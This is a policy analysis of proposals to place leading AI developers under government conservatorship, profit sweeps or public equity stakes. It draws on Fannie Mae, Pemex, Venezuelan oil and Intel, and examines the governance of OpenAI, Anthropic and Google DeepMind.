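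*An End to AI Competition?*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that the bill would slow innovation and weaken competition because the same owner would have directors at every large developer. The article doesn't estimate how much investment would be lost, but its concern about competition has some merit. A fund that owned half of each of two rivals would gain little if one spent billions to take customers from the other, and might prefer that neither did. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same goals.

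Less spending would not always be harmful. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, when investors put in too much and lost heavily. A levy that discouraged duplicate training runs might save money. But the matching rule in S. 4825 would penalize every project paid for with new shares, including worthwhile ones.

### The commitment problem

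A government that takes the profits of past investments loses nothing at first, because the developer has already built the data centers and trained the models, and they go on earning money. It loses new investment later, because investors who have seen it take profits once expect it to do so again. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982) shows how potential investors who foresee a seizure change their plans to avoid it, so a government can lose investment without ever seizing anything.

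In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called the same problem the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a government offers good terms to a foreign company that has not yet built its mine, because the company can still choose another country. The company cannot move the mine once it is built, so the government then raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine.

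Fannie Mae's shareholders had a similar experience when the Treasury imposed the sweep just as the company was recovering. Rich democracies have also changed terms for oil companies. The United Kingdom raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall 1990, working paper).

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994), the published version of that paper, examines when a government will keep its word if no court can force it to. If the government and the company deal with each other only once, the government takes everything, and a company that knows this never invests. The same happens if both know which deal will be the last. The government will keep a promise only if it expects to gain more from future investment than from taking everything now.

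Investors in the earlier project put in 10 every year, and it returns 15. The state takes 3 and investors receive 12, just enough to satisfy them. The state could take all 15 in any year, but then nobody would invest again. Receiving 3 every year is worth more to the state than taking 15 once only if it values a payment next year at more than 80 percent of the same payment now. A government that expects to lose the next election might not value next year's payment that highly.

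Investors can respond by funding a smaller project, which leaves the state less to take. Suppose the project costs 4 and returns 7, and investors need 4.8 back. The state then receives 2.2 a year, and it keeps its promise as long as it values next year's payment at more than about 69 percent of the same payment now. The smaller project creates less wealth, but even a less patient government will keep its promise.

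In the model, investment therefore starts too low. It rises over time if the company and the government agree to postpone most of the government's income, because a government that has yet to receive most of its income would lose more by breaking the deal. Sometimes investment reaches the level it would have had with enforceable contracts. Meanwhile, the company's expected future returns fall, as Vernon predicted.

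Companies have sometimes invested in stages when government policy was uncertain. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. According to Thomas and Worrall, it later resumed the project in six separate stages, and an executive said the company wanted to "make sure the incentives are still there". An AI developer could build data centers in stages, but training a frontier model that way would be harder, because a half-finished training run is worth much less than half as much as a finished model.

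An American developer could at least sue, and the risk of having to pay compensation would make the government's promises more believable. But the courts let the net worth sweep stand and awarded shareholders only a tiny fraction of the money it took. After that case, investors would probably want the limits on any sweep written into a contract that the government could not change on its own.

### Is an AI developer like an oil field?

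Governments are especially tempted to seize oil fields, because a field can produce for decades after an investor has paid for it. Companies that keep supplying new technology are less at risk of seizure. Eden and colleagues describe studies in which high-technology manufacturers kept their bargaining power because governments still wanted their next products. One of the studies covered American, British and other European companies in India from 1973 to 1985.

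An AI model is more like a shale oil well than a conventional one because it loses its value quickly. Shale wells run down so fast that production collapses when drilling stops. Oil & Gas Journal's *Journally Speaking* reports an argument that a government that seized the wells would soon have almost no output or cash flow. An AI model similarly loses its commercial value as rivals release better ones. Chips and data centers keep their value longer, so companies that own a lot of computing have more to fear from seizure than those that rent it.

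A government's inability to run the business also protects investors. In the model in *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp 2008), companies keep investing only if the government would be sufficiently worse than they are at using the assets. The risk that a conservatorship would fail because researchers left would therefore reassure investors beforehand. If AI systems took over most of the research, officials could run a seized developer with far fewer researchers, and investors would lose much of that protection.

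A more speculative danger follows from the point about last deals. A government might believe that a developer was about to build a system so capable that nobody would need to attract private investment again. It would then expect to lose no future investment by taking everything. Investors who foresaw this would want their money back before it happened, or would not invest at all.

A developer's success also increases the government's temptation to take control of it. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, which covers nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006, finds that governments are more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. The United States has stronger courts than most countries that seized them, but a developer earning enormous profits would still be a much more attractive target than one losing money.

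### Venezuela

Oil companies invested heavily in Venezuela in the 1940s and 1950s, when the state took about half of their profits. The state's share began to rise in the late 1950s and reached 94 percent in 1974, the year before nationalization, according to *Comment to "Oil Production in Latin America"* (2008).

Exploration began to fall in 1957, about when the state's share began to rise. Production kept growing for years because the companies went on pumping oil they had already found, but reserves stagnated and then shrank. Productivity rose until 1970 and then collapsed, five years before the government formally nationalized the industry.

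The timing fits the commitment problem well, although cheap oil in the Middle East gave companies another reason to explore elsewhere. The timing also shows why governments underestimate the harm. The Baker Institute's *Is Resource Nationalism Fading in Latin America?* notes that a fall in oil investment can take years to have its full effect. A government that swept an AI developer's profits would probably see the effects much sooner, because customers can compare the developer's newest model with a rival's within days.

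### Pemex

Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, is a better test of what happens when a state takes a company's earnings and the company tries to invest anyway. In 2013, according to Mexico Business News, it paid taxes and duties equal to 119 percent of its operating income and ended the year with a net loss of $12.9 billion. A profit sweep would have taken less, because Pemex's payments were based largely on its oil revenue and were due even when it made a loss.

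With so little left, Pemex borrowed to pay for its investments. Mexico News Daily put its debt at $110.3 billion soon after the start of the coronavirus pandemic. In effect, Pemex borrowed to replace money the state had collected from it, and the state later had to help it repay the lenders. From 2019 through 2024, federal support, including capital and tax relief, came to 1.38 trillion pesos, or about 230 billion pesos a year, according to IMCO (2025), a Mexican research institute.

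The Mexican government also cut its share of Pemex's profits from 65 percent in 2019 to 30 percent by 2024 (Rigzone, *Pemex Turning Into One of Mexican Gov's Heaviest Financial Burdens*). In 2025, Pemex kept 75 percent of the oil revenue, or 728 billion of 968 billion pesos (Mexico Daily Post, *In 2025 the Mexican government suffered a net loss from Pemex*, 2026).

Pemex's investment fell, though it should have recovered if taxes had been the only thing holding the company back. An analyst in El Informador's *Pemex tiene el peor año en producción* calls investment in 2025 the lowest since at least 2008. Output averaged about 1.6 million barrels a day, the lowest since 1990. Pemex began drilling 217 wells in 2023, 138 in 2024 and 78 in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Mexico's upstream sector shows managed decline amid falling drilling activity* (2026).

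Some of the decline came from the depletion of Pemex's older fields rather than from taxes. The government also used much of its support for debt, pensions and a new refinery that went well over its $8 billion budget. Pemex still owed its suppliers about $20 billion in early 2026, according to an estimate in El Financiero's *Elevan 34% inversión de Pemex; se enfoca en producir más* (2026), so it could not put all of its tax relief into new wells.

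Pemex now plans to invest more. Its budget for 2026 is 425 billion pesos, 34 percent above 2025, which implies spending of about 317 billion in 2025. By October 2026 its financial debt was 21 percent lower than in 2024, and it planned to invest 1.85 trillion pesos from 2025 through 2030 (El Financiero's *Pemex reduce su deuda 21% y alista inversión de 1.8 billones* (2026)). It has not yet shown that it can carry out the plan.

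Pemex's history supports the claim that taking a company's earnings can leave it with too little to invest, and suggests that returning the earnings may not quickly repair the damage. It is of little use for predicting how private investors would react, because the state owns all of Pemex. Lenders kept lending to Pemex partly because they expected the government to support it. If lenders didn't expect the same for an AI developer, it would probably have to cut its spending much earlier and would build up less debt.

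### Intel

Intel fared very differently after the US government bought shares in it in August 2025. By April 2026 those shares were worth about four times what the government had paid. Intel also still attracted private investment, and in September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of its shares.

The deal that gave the government a stake in Intel had few of the features that discourage investors, since it brought the company money and left the board in charge. Investors may have hoped that the government, as a shareholder, would send Intel more business.

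A government stake may attract private money. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI companies that had received both government and private venture capital, 71 percent of which had received the government's money first. Private investors may have taken the government's investment as a sign of official support, or the government may have picked companies that private investors would have funded anyway.

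Intel's share price cannot show which effect is stronger, because demand for chips rose sharply over the same months and nobody knows what the shares would have been worth without the government's deal. A higher share price also does not necessarily mean more investment, since Intel could have become more valuable by canceling expensive factories.

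## Effects on the firm's mission

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they exist to make AI benefit humanity, and they also have to earn money for investors. A conservator would add its own goals. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had a public mission and private shareholders when FHFA took them over in 2008, and they have since served the housing policy of whichever administration was in office.

### The housing mission since 2008

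Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to support affordable mortgages (Cornelissen, 2026). A conservator usually has the narrower job of restoring a company to health. In *Collins v. Yellen*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) allowed the two companies' conservator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to put the public's interests ahead of theirs and to decide what the public needs.

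Administrations of both parties have used the companies for their own policies. In 2009 the Treasury had Fannie Mae administer its program to reduce struggling homeowners' payments. In 2011 Congress made both companies raise the fee they charge for guaranteeing a mortgage by 0.1 percentage points to help pay for a payroll tax cut. The increase, about $300 a year on a $300,000 loan, continued after the tax cut ended. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade publication, reported an estimate that extending the increase for two years and lowering the loan size limit would reduce the federal deficit by nearly $15 billion over ten years.

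In January 2026 President Trump announced on social media that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to bring down mortgage rates. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Fannie, Freddie to Buy $200 Billion of Mortgage Debt* (2026) reports that he described this as a way to cut housing costs before the November midterm elections and cited the cash the companies had built up. Four days after the announcement, FHFA raised the limit on each company's bond holdings from $40 billion to $225 billion, according to an email obtained by the Associated Press (2026). Analysts cited by Fortune (2026) thought the purchases might lower rates by up to 0.25 percentage points, which would save about $48 a month on a new $300,000 loan. Ed DeMarco, who ran FHFA when it agreed to the net worth sweep, said that would not make much difference.

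Under the U.S. Code, no other agency may direct FHFA when it acts as conservator. The White House was still able to intervene, because the president is not an agency and can dismiss FHFA's director at will. The purchases also show a drawback of letting a controlled company build reserves for a bad year, which is that the money is also available for a president's plans.

The companies' mission is still in their charters, but FHFA decides how much they must do to fulfill it, and that has changed with the administration too. Getter notes that FHFA directs them to pursue the goals for low- and moderate-income households that their charters require. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, FHFA has scaled back the affordable-housing and fair-lending requirements for 2026 to 2028.

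The sweep did not stop the companies from supporting the mortgage market. The Supreme Court noted that they bought at least 11 million home mortgages between 2012 and 2016, while the Treasury was taking nearly all their profits. They could do this because guaranteeing mortgages makes money. An AI developer's safety research often doesn't make money, so the developer's mission would be easier to deprive of funds.

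### Safety, revenue or national power

A conservator might take over an AI developer to make it safer, to collect its profits, or to strengthen the country against rivals. The table shows how each aim would probably affect the company's decisions. Its entries are inferences, since no government has put an AI developer into conservatorship.

| Conservator's aim | Safety research | Release decisions | Prices |
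|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | More money, especially for testing | Slower, with access limited at first to customers the company has checked | High enough to pay for the testing |
| Revenue | Work that prevents lawsuits or keeps customers continues; other work shrinks | As soon as a release looks profitable | Whatever earns the most |
| National power | More work on protecting the weights and on reliability in military use | Government first, some foreign customers never | Low for the government and perhaps its allies |

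A conservator that wanted safety would still need income. If it delayed every release, it would soon have less to spend on research, unless the state paid or the company had a large reserve.

A conservator that wanted revenue would still fund some safety work, because businesses will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data. It would be most tempted to cut work on dangers that are years away, or work that would mostly benefit people who are not customers.

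The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of what a government seeking national power would want. A conservator could sign a new contract without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Federal officials would then act for both sides, as they did in the 2008 funding agreements.

A conservator's aims can change without a new law. The Federal Housing Finance Agency took over Fannie Mae to steady the mortgage market, later agreed to send the company's profits to the Treasury, and then used it to push down mortgage rates. If an AI developer were placed in conservatorship for safety reasons, its conservator could have quite different priorities after the next election.

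### Political use of an AI model

An AI developer would be more useful to a politician than a mortgage company would be. A president could order cheaper subscriptions before an election, much as Trump tried to lower mortgage rates, and could also try to influence what the model tells people. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, published by the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn that a government with a large stake might limit a model's criticism of officials or gain access to users' data. Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former mayor of New York, wrote that the opportunities for propaganda would "make George Orwell blush", Fortune (2026) reports.

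The First Amendment stops the government from censoring people but generally does not restrict private companies, and a company in conservatorship may count as private. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not part of the government for constitutional purposes because FHFA's control was not permanent. By contrast, the Congressional Budget Office's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* treats both companies as "effectively part of the government". Officials could therefore control an AI model's answers while its users had no constitutional claim against the company. A conservatorship law could close this gap by applying the First Amendment to the developer while the conservator is in charge.

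### A profitable model that the staff want to withhold

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has finished a model that should earn $8 billion. Its safety staff want to withhold the model because they think there is a 2 percent chance that it will cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. These figures are invented.

The expected cost of releasing the model is 2 percent of $1 trillion, or $20 billion, far more than the profit. But the shareholders can lose at most the $100 billion the company is worth. Their share of the expected cost is $2 billion, so they expect to gain $6 billion from the release. Everyone else bears the other $18 billion. Directors who thought only of shareholders would overrule the staff and release the model.

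A conservator seeking safety would probably agree with the staff, which is the best reason to have one. But the conservator might also be too cautious. If the chance of disaster were 0.2 percent, the expected cost would be $2 billion, and the release might be worth the risk. The public would blame an official for a disaster, but would rarely notice the benefits it missed from an unreleased model.

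A conservator judged on revenue would release the model. The government as a whole would be worse off on average, since it would have to deal with any disaster, but that cost would not appear in the conservator's accounts. A conservator seeking national power might keep the model from the public and give it to the military. This would help if the danger came from criminals using the model, but much less if it came from the model's own behavior.

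Conservatorship would also leave staff with fewer people to appeal to. In an ordinary company they can take their case to the directors, and at Anthropic a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. A conservator with FHFA's powers would take over the trust's votes and those of every other shareholder. Staff could still resign or go to Congress. A law could give them a better option by requiring the conservator to send serious objections to a separate safety agency before a release.

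### The directors' clause in S. 4825

Senator Sanders's bill, by contrast, would keep the company's board in place and let the public fund choose some of its members. The U.S. Senate text requires those directors to pursue the commission's goals, such as public safety, worker welfare, fair competition and solvency. They may do so "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company" or its other shareholders.

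Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation are supposed to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. A director who voted to withhold the $8 billion model could be sued, although courts usually defer to a board's honest business judgment. The bill would remove this risk for the fund's directors, and nobody could challenge a decision by the whole board for advancing the goals. The clause does not mention other misconduct, so it would presumably not protect a director who took a bribe.

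The clause also overrides the duty of directors at a public benefit corporation to balance the company's stated purpose against other interests. At Anthropic, the fund's directors could therefore put the bill's goals ahead of the company's own mission. The two would often coincide, but a director might, for example, argue that fair competition required Anthropic to share research that its safety staff wanted to keep secret.

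The bill's clause protecting directors lets them pursue the public interest, but the bill does not set priorities among its goals when they conflict. Withholding the dangerous model serves public safety. But a director worried about solvency might want the $8 billion, one worried about workers might oppose even a safe model that would replace them, and both could claim the clause's protection.

Senator Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that equal representation on the boards would let the government block harmful decisions. That is true of decisions that need the board's approval. But managers often release models without a board vote, and the fund's directors could not pass a resolution to stop them with only half the votes. They would need one more vote, or an existing rule that every major release requires board approval.

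The bill limits the dismissal of the seven commissioners who would choose these directors, but that protection would probably fail. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down an identically worded limit on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The Court protected the Federal Reserve's independence in a separate case that day, but DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. Without the bill's protection, a president could dismiss commissioners who opposed a release, though the replacements would still have to come from lists drawn up by congressional leaders.

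The public might not learn much about what the fund's directors did. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report each year on the actions of commissioners who sit on company boards. But another provision bars commissioners from sitting on those boards, so the annual reporting requirement, read literally, would cover nobody. Congress could easily fix this by applying the requirement to the directors the commission chooses.

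### Regulating a company and profiting from it

A government that owns part of an AI developer may regulate it less strictly. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that regulators might hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the government's shares, and that procurement officials might favor a company the government partly owns. They add that a president could pressure the company for political reasons and justify it as protecting the public's investment. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for internet users' rights, gave a similar warning about enforcement, according to Latitude Media.

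Adam Thierer objects to government stakes of any size. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he calls equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization and argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support. He also expects companies to spend more time pleasing the government than their customers. Thierer and the Cato authors want the government to rely on general laws instead.

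Latitude Media gives electricity regulation as an example of the conflict. Federal regulators have been writing rules on how quickly large data centers can connect to the grid and who pays for the upgrades. One proposal would let data centers connect sooner if they agreed to use less power when supplies were short, and would charge them the full cost of upgrades. A government that owned half of the AI industry would have a reason to make faster connections easy to get and to pass more of the cost to other customers.

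The size of the conflict depends on the kind of rule. The next table shows what the government gains or loses when it fines a company 10, and when it gives an order, such as to withhold a model, that costs the company 10 in profit. The figures exclude taxes, and the last row is for a company that already has its full reserve.

| Government's claim on the company | Fine of 10 | Order that costs the company 10 |
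|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | 0 |
| 5 percent of the shares | +9.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 percent of the shares | +5 | −5 |
| Full profit sweep | 0 | −10 |

A government that owns half of an AI developer still makes money by fining it. If the fine is $10 million, the government collects $10 million and its shares lose $5 million in value. If it orders the developer to withhold a model, it collects nothing and loses its share of the profit. Ownership therefore gives the government much more reason to avoid the decisions that matter most for AI safety than to avoid imposing ordinary penalties.

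Taxes create the same conflict. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, an order that costs a profitable company $10 costs the government $2.10 in tax revenue, even if it owns no shares. A 5 percent stake would add only about $0.40 to that loss. So the Cato and R Street argument is convincing against a half stake or a sweep, but financially weak against the 5 percent stake OpenAI suggested.

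A small stake could still matter politically because it would attract attention that tax receipts from one company do not. Mukunda argues in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* that anyone with a phone could check the value of the government's shares every day, and that politicians would want it to keep rising before each election.

### The case for public control

Private owners also want revenue. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) point out that the founders of both companies feared what profit-seeking firms would do with AI, and argue that market incentives then "co-opted" the founders too. OpenAI's decision to drop its limit on investors' profits supports their argument. So does the example of the withheld model, which private shareholders would have released without any pressure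 from the government.

Senator Sanders argues that AI will change nearly everyone's life, while a few executives and investors decide how. If the public had votes, the people who bear the risks could take part in the decisions. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, also values the bill for giving the public a voice alongside private investors. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict their products will destroy many people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

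Some supporters consider the money secondary. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. Tucker has called democratic control a bigger reason for the Sanders bill than revenue, according to IELP Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026).

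A public body can also be easier to hold to account. Congress can question its officials and cut its budget, journalists can request its records, and voters can replace the president who appointed them. People outside a private company can't vote out its chief executive unless they own shares. But a presidential election is a poor way to judge a single decision about a model, especially if the government keeps the details secret. Wilkins and Tucker themselves complain that the Trump administration bought into companies with almost no public debate. Meyerson (2026) makes a similar point, recalling the socialist Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part is to socialize it.

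Public control does not always require ownership. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that the government, which owned no shares in Anthropic, made the company restrict access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator can stop a release in this way, but it is less able to make a company do more safety research or serve customers who cannot pay much, both of which supporters of public control also want.

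Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would separate public control from the government's interest in profit. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they propose raising money by taxing data centers' energy or AI use, and having public institutions build models that compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that has transparent training data but is well behind the best commercial models. They later proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if both failed as businesses. A national laboratory has no share price for officials to protect, but taxpayers would have to cover its costs. If OpenAI's operating loss continued for a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would total $43.6 billion, more than a fifth of the roughly $200 billion the federal government spends on research and development.

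### How governments have treated companies they control

Some direct evidence indicates that regulators are more lenient toward public bodies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them for violations. The difference may not be due to profit, since a fine on a public water utility falls on local taxpayers or customers. Local governments owned most of these public bodies, while state or federal agencies enforced the rules. A federal agency regulating a federally controlled developer would be even closer to it.

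Volkswagen, which Wilkins and Tucker cite as an example of public ownership, supports both sides. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 percent of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and has used its influence to resist factory closures. Volkswagen still fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which American regulators exposed in 2015. But prosecutors in Lower Saxony later fined the company €1 billion, and the money went to the state. This fits the table, because a state that owns only part of a company still profits from fining it.

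Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and that American public pension funds put returns ahead of the public interest. They give no data for either claim. Norway's climate record is mixed. It has kept opening new oil fields, but it has also taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991, when the state owned all of Statoil, its largest oil company.

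The British government's intervention at British Steel is better evidence for public control, because it kept open furnaces that the owner was preparing to close. FHFA also made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac standardize parts of their business, and Getter warns that private shareholders might reverse this if it reduced their profits. In both cases, the government got a company to do something its owners had little reason to do.

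FHFA relaxed its own rules at Fannie Mae to carry out the president's policy rather than to raise the company's value. It lifted the limit on bond holdings within days of Trump's announcement, though this exposed the companies it controlled to larger losses. This suggests that officials may be just as willing to overlook risks when a controlled company does what they want, even at a loss, as when they are protecting its profits, which is what critics of public ownership mostly expect. Officials could likewise overlook the risks of a model that an AI developer is building for the military.

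Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes keeping the government's shares in a separate fund with few or no votes, and giving the company no exemption from safety, liability or competition law. These rules are sensible for a small stake, but under them the government would give up the influence Senator Sanders wants. They also would not work for a conservator, whose job is to run the company.

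Dividing the work between two agencies might not be enough either, since FHFA and the Treasury agreed on the net worth sweep together. A safer arrangement would fix the government's payment in advance, so that the government received the same amount whether or not the developer released its next model. The conservator could still be too cautious, or too eager to help the military, but it would have no financial reason to overrule the safety staff.

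## How ownership and funding change the outcome

Suppose the US government imposed the same terms on every leading AI developer: a conservator takes charge, the Treasury collects all net worth above a $3 billion reserve, and shareholders keep their shares. No law allows this today, so its effects can only be inferred. They would vary a great deal from one developer to another, because the people who control a developer often own little of it, and because some developers spend investors' money while others spend advertising profits.

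### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's business through Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It also owns about a quarter of the company's stock. Microsoft is the other very large owner, with a stake worth $135 billion according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the 2025 restructuring. The company is still private, but its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list its shares in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

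A conservator with FHFA's powers would take the foundation's place in choosing directors, but would not automatically get the foundation's other powers. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, a power backed by a contract with the company. If only the company were in conservatorship, the committee could still refuse a release that the conservator wanted, at least until the conservator canceled the contract. Another contract obliges the company to provide staff time, research and access to models to the foundation without charge. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. A conservator collecting a surplus for the Treasury would probably want to end that contract too.

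OpenAI's operations produce no surplus for the government to take. Limiting the company to a small reserve would instead let the government take much of the about $130 billion on its balance sheet, most of which presumably came from investors.

The foundation would be among the biggest losers. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, so nearly all of its charitable work is still to come. If investors expected a sweep to last, the foundation would lose most of the money for that work.

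### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's foundation is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so both states had a say when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object in return for the commitments in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

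Under the memorandum, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the transactions that require notice. Senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes.

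Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured similar terms, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

These powers are much weaker than a conservator's. Bonta cannot choose a director, approve a budget or order a halt to a training run, and the memorandum contains no terms on earnings or reserves. If the foundation plans a bad deal, he has three weeks to study it and, presumably, to ask a court to block it.

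Bonta also has to protect different people. A sweep sends money to the Treasury, but charity law reserves the foundation's money for its charitable purpose. He might therefore have to oppose a federal sweep, or at least seek compensation for the charity. A valid federal statute would override state law, so he could probably delay the sweep but not prevent it.

Charity law can give a government considerable power over a business that a charity controls. In 2002 the trust that funds a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, tried to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trust gave up within weeks. Courts can also remove a charity's directors for serious breaches of duty. At OpenAI, new foundation directors could then replace the company's board. Removing directors this way is probably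 the closest thing to a conservatorship that a government could seek at a leading developer today, but it would require proof of wrongdoing and would bring the state no income.

The weak point in the current arrangement is that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, says that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. One of them is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding such a director.

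The foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is also less secure than it sounds. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes Delaware's terms as giving the foundation exclusive authority to appoint and remove them. But the California memorandum uses "sole" only for appointments. The *november update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that the right to dismiss is not exclusive.

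### Anthropic

At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board and the founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to vote that share, so four of them can decide. Holders of ordinary shares, which began trading publicly in November 2026, have the other 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

A conservator would take control from the trust and the founders. Ordinary shareholders would lose income, as would partners such as Google and Amazon, which hold non-voting shares. The founders would lose income as well as control, because each also holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, counting some options. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so charities would eventually bear much of the founders'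 financial loss, as at OpenAI.

The trust might resist a conservator less than the founders would. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Its trustees have no money at stake, and they might welcome a conservator if they thought it would be more careful than the founders.

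A sweep would probably anger public shareholders much more than private ones. OpenAI's owners are a fairly small group of large investors who could negotiate in private. Anthropic's shares trade every day, so a sweep would immediately lower the value of ordinary people's savings.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could take control of Anthropic by seizing only its two controlling shares, neither of which has any claim on profits. At a company with 100 million identical shares worth $2 each, the government would have to seize just over half of them and pay about $102 million. Porcaro thinks the compensation for Anthropic could be well below the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to list. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak case for payment, because the company had warned them that the trust could act against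 their financial interests.

The discount might be smaller than Porcaro expects. Buyers often pay 20 to 30 percent above the market price for a whole company, partly because they get control. A 20 percent premium on $1.4 trillion would be $280 billion, and the founders would surely ask a court to consider that figure. But they created these shares to protect a mission rather than to sell them, so a court would have no market price to go by.

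The two shares would let the government choose the directors, but they would also give it no money, because any dividend would still go to the other shareholders. To impose a sweep, the government would have to make the company sign a new agreement with the Treasury, and Delaware's courts can review the fairness of a deal in which a controlling shareholder is on both sides. Porcaro's method would therefore be much better suited to stopping a dangerous model than to raising income.

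### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside shareholders of its own. Alphabet's Class B shares, which belong to its founders and other insiders, carry ten votes each, while its Class A shares carry one and its Class C shares none.

A conservator for all of Alphabet would also run Google Search, YouTube and a large advertising business. A conservator for DeepMind alone would depend on Alphabet for chips, data centers and access to customers. Alphabet could resist without breaking any rule by moving DeepMind's best researchers to another division or giving DeepMind less computing power the following year.

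Another problem with sweeping only DeepMind's profit is that this profit would depend on what the rest of Alphabet pays for its models. Suppose an AI unit costs 10 a year to run. The rest of the group uses the unit's models in products that bring in 30, and has other costs of 12. The group's profit is 8 whatever the unit charges for them.

| Price the group pays its AI unit | AI unit's profit | Profit of the rest of the group | Sweep of the AI unit collects |
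|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Managers who expected a sweep would set the price at 10 or less. They would not have to hide anything, because no price is obviously correct.

DeepMind's British company used to earn its revenue by doing research for other parts of Alphabet. Its published accounts show a loss of about £477 million for 2019 and a profit of about £44 million for 2020, mainly because revenue from within the group roughly tripled to £826 million. A sweep would have collected nothing for 2019 and something for 2020, even though DeepMind had not found any new outside customers.

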